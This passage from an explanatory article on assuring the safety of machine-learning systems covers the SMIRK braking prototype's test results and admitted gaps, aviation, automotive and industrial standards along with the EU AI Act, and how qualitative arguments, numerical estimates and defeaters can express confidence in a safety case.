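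At first, Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for major changes such as nightfall, but a cone on the road altered too few pixels to stand out. Cutting out the detected object and stretching it to a standard shape worked better, but the autoencoder still could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders at close range, which they attribute to a shortage of close-up training images. They turned it off for anything within 10 metres, so SMIRK lacks this protection against ghost braking at those distances.

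#### Braking tests and admitted gaps

Tests of the complete system covered 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both collisions counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking. In 13 further scenarios with basic shapes, SMIRK never braked.

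The 25 scenarios systematically covered different conditions, so they are useful for finding faults but not for estimating a failure rate. Even if they had been a random sample of encounters, braking in all of them would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in at most 11% of encounters.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of the gaps. The simulated scenes contain almost nothing except what they put there, so the network saw very few examples of things that are not pedestrians. Every human figure has the same radar signature, and all the basic shapes share another. People at the edge of the picture are harder to detect, with 22% missed once the check is on, and the requirements exclude anyone sitting or lying in the road. They warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle, but conclude that the evidence is sufficient for its stated operating domain. That conclusion seems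 too generous given the construction worker and the substituted limit, though they deserve credit for publishing enough for a reader to dispute it.

### What regulators ask for

Aviation authorities normally expect developers to specify, build and test software in a documented order, often drawn as a V. According to Christensen and colleagues, the concept paper of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds phases for training and verifying the learned part, turning the V into a W. Applicants have to test the model against formal requirements and show that it behaves stably throughout its operating domain, including in unusual cases. The agency does not consider statistical testing alone sufficient, because no finite test set can cover a very large input space.

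Under learning-assurance objective LM-04, EASA asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds. It acknowledges that these bounds are usually too loose for large networks, so calculating one may give an applicant little useful evidence. The applicant could choose a simpler model, or avoid the problem by comparing the network with a reference table at every grid point, as Safety Nets do.

How much evidence an applicant needs also depends on what a failure could cause. Aviation's design assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that developers can follow conventional processes for learned systems up to level C, including a system that recognises runway signs. They say developers need methods specific to AI for levels A and B.

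The concept paper is guidance for future certification. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first set of proposed rules for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for learned systems in aircraft. Christensen and colleagues, who call it AS6983, still described it as forthcoming in 2026. Other researchers have already arranged the evidence for a Safety Net as a structured argument under the standard's draft objectives.

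Carmakers use a different division, in which ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For the fire detector, a snapped sensor wire would fall under the first, and a smouldering cable that working electronics fail to recognise would fall under the second. Borg and colleagues explain that developers following ISO 21448 test the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely these are. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence about the data, the system's design and its verification.

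For industrial equipment such as the fire detector, the closest document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can analyse it. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary properties. Class III covers AI for which they cannot identify such methods. A linear SVM with two features would be much easier to place in Class I than a large neural network. The document is guidance, so a manufacturer cannot certify a product against it.

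The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by their use, so an SVM and a neural network in the same alarm would face the same duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives new starting dates for the duties on high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

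### Can confidence be a number?

The 95% confidence from the 2,995 fires covers only the chance that the sample was lucky. Engineers may also doubt whether the labels are right or whether the test chamber resembles the plant. They disagree about whether to express these doubts as numbers.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from 2011 in which the developer writes a second argument that gives reasons to trust each part of the safety argument, without using an overall number. For the fire detector, she would have to defend the description of the plant, the quality of the test results, and the step from "no misses in the chamber" to "few misses in the plant". She also lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are small enough to accept.

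Other researchers assign a degree of confidence to each part of the safety case and calculate the overall confidence from these. Some use Bayesian inference, and others use Dempster–Shafer belief functions, which let an assessor leave some belief uncommitted when the evidence favours neither side.

Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the labels are right, 90% sure that the test fires are typical of the plant, and 95% sure that the installed detector matches the tested one. If the three doubts are independent, the chance that all three claims are true is 77%. It could be as low as 75% if the doubts never overlap, or as high as 90% if they overlap completely. Burton and colleagues object that the initial figures are uncertain and subjective. If asked how confident they are in the 90%, the engineers need a second figure, and then a third to support the second.

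Burton and colleagues also draw on a scale of uncertainty that explains why some doubts are harder to quantify than others. The lowest level is chance, such as which fire breaks out next. The second is the limited confidence that a sample of test fires can give. The third is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, for which engineers may have only subjective probabilities. At the highest level, engineers do not know enough about how the system and its surroundings work to give reliable numbers, as with a type of fire that nobody has imagined.

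Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that the plant owner has to decide about the sprinklers anyway, and that an estimate at least makes it clear which doubt matters most. In the example, better labels would help more than another check of the installed chip. Conservative Bayesian inference partly addresses the objection that such estimates are subjective, but the result still depends heavily on prior beliefs that engineers have to supply.

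Adelard, a British safety consultancy, promotes the use of defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not hold. For example, if a developer claims that the test fires are typical of fires at the plant, a reviewer might object that none of the tests included a lithium battery. The developer can respond by showing that the plant has no lithium batteries or by testing the detector on burning ones. She can also narrow the claim to exclude battery stores, or record the doubt as one the owner must accept.

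Listing defeaters, or doubts about the safety case, makes reviewers look for reasons to reject it, which helps counter the developer's wish for it to pass. In eliminative induction, an assessor who has removed eight of ten listed doubts reports eight out of ten. This score does not mean that the claim has an 80% chance of being true, because the two remaining doubts may be the most serious and the list omits any doubt the reviewers did not think of.

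Burton and colleagues conclude that a safety case needs qualitative argument as well as quantitative evidence, and that developers have to keep revising it after the system enters service. For example, Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate cancer system whose developers had followed AMLAS but had to reconsider their hazard analysis once the system was in use, because it could identify cancer correctly and still mark too little of the affected tissue. The developers had not identified that hazard at the design stage, so their confidence calculations at that stage could not have included it.
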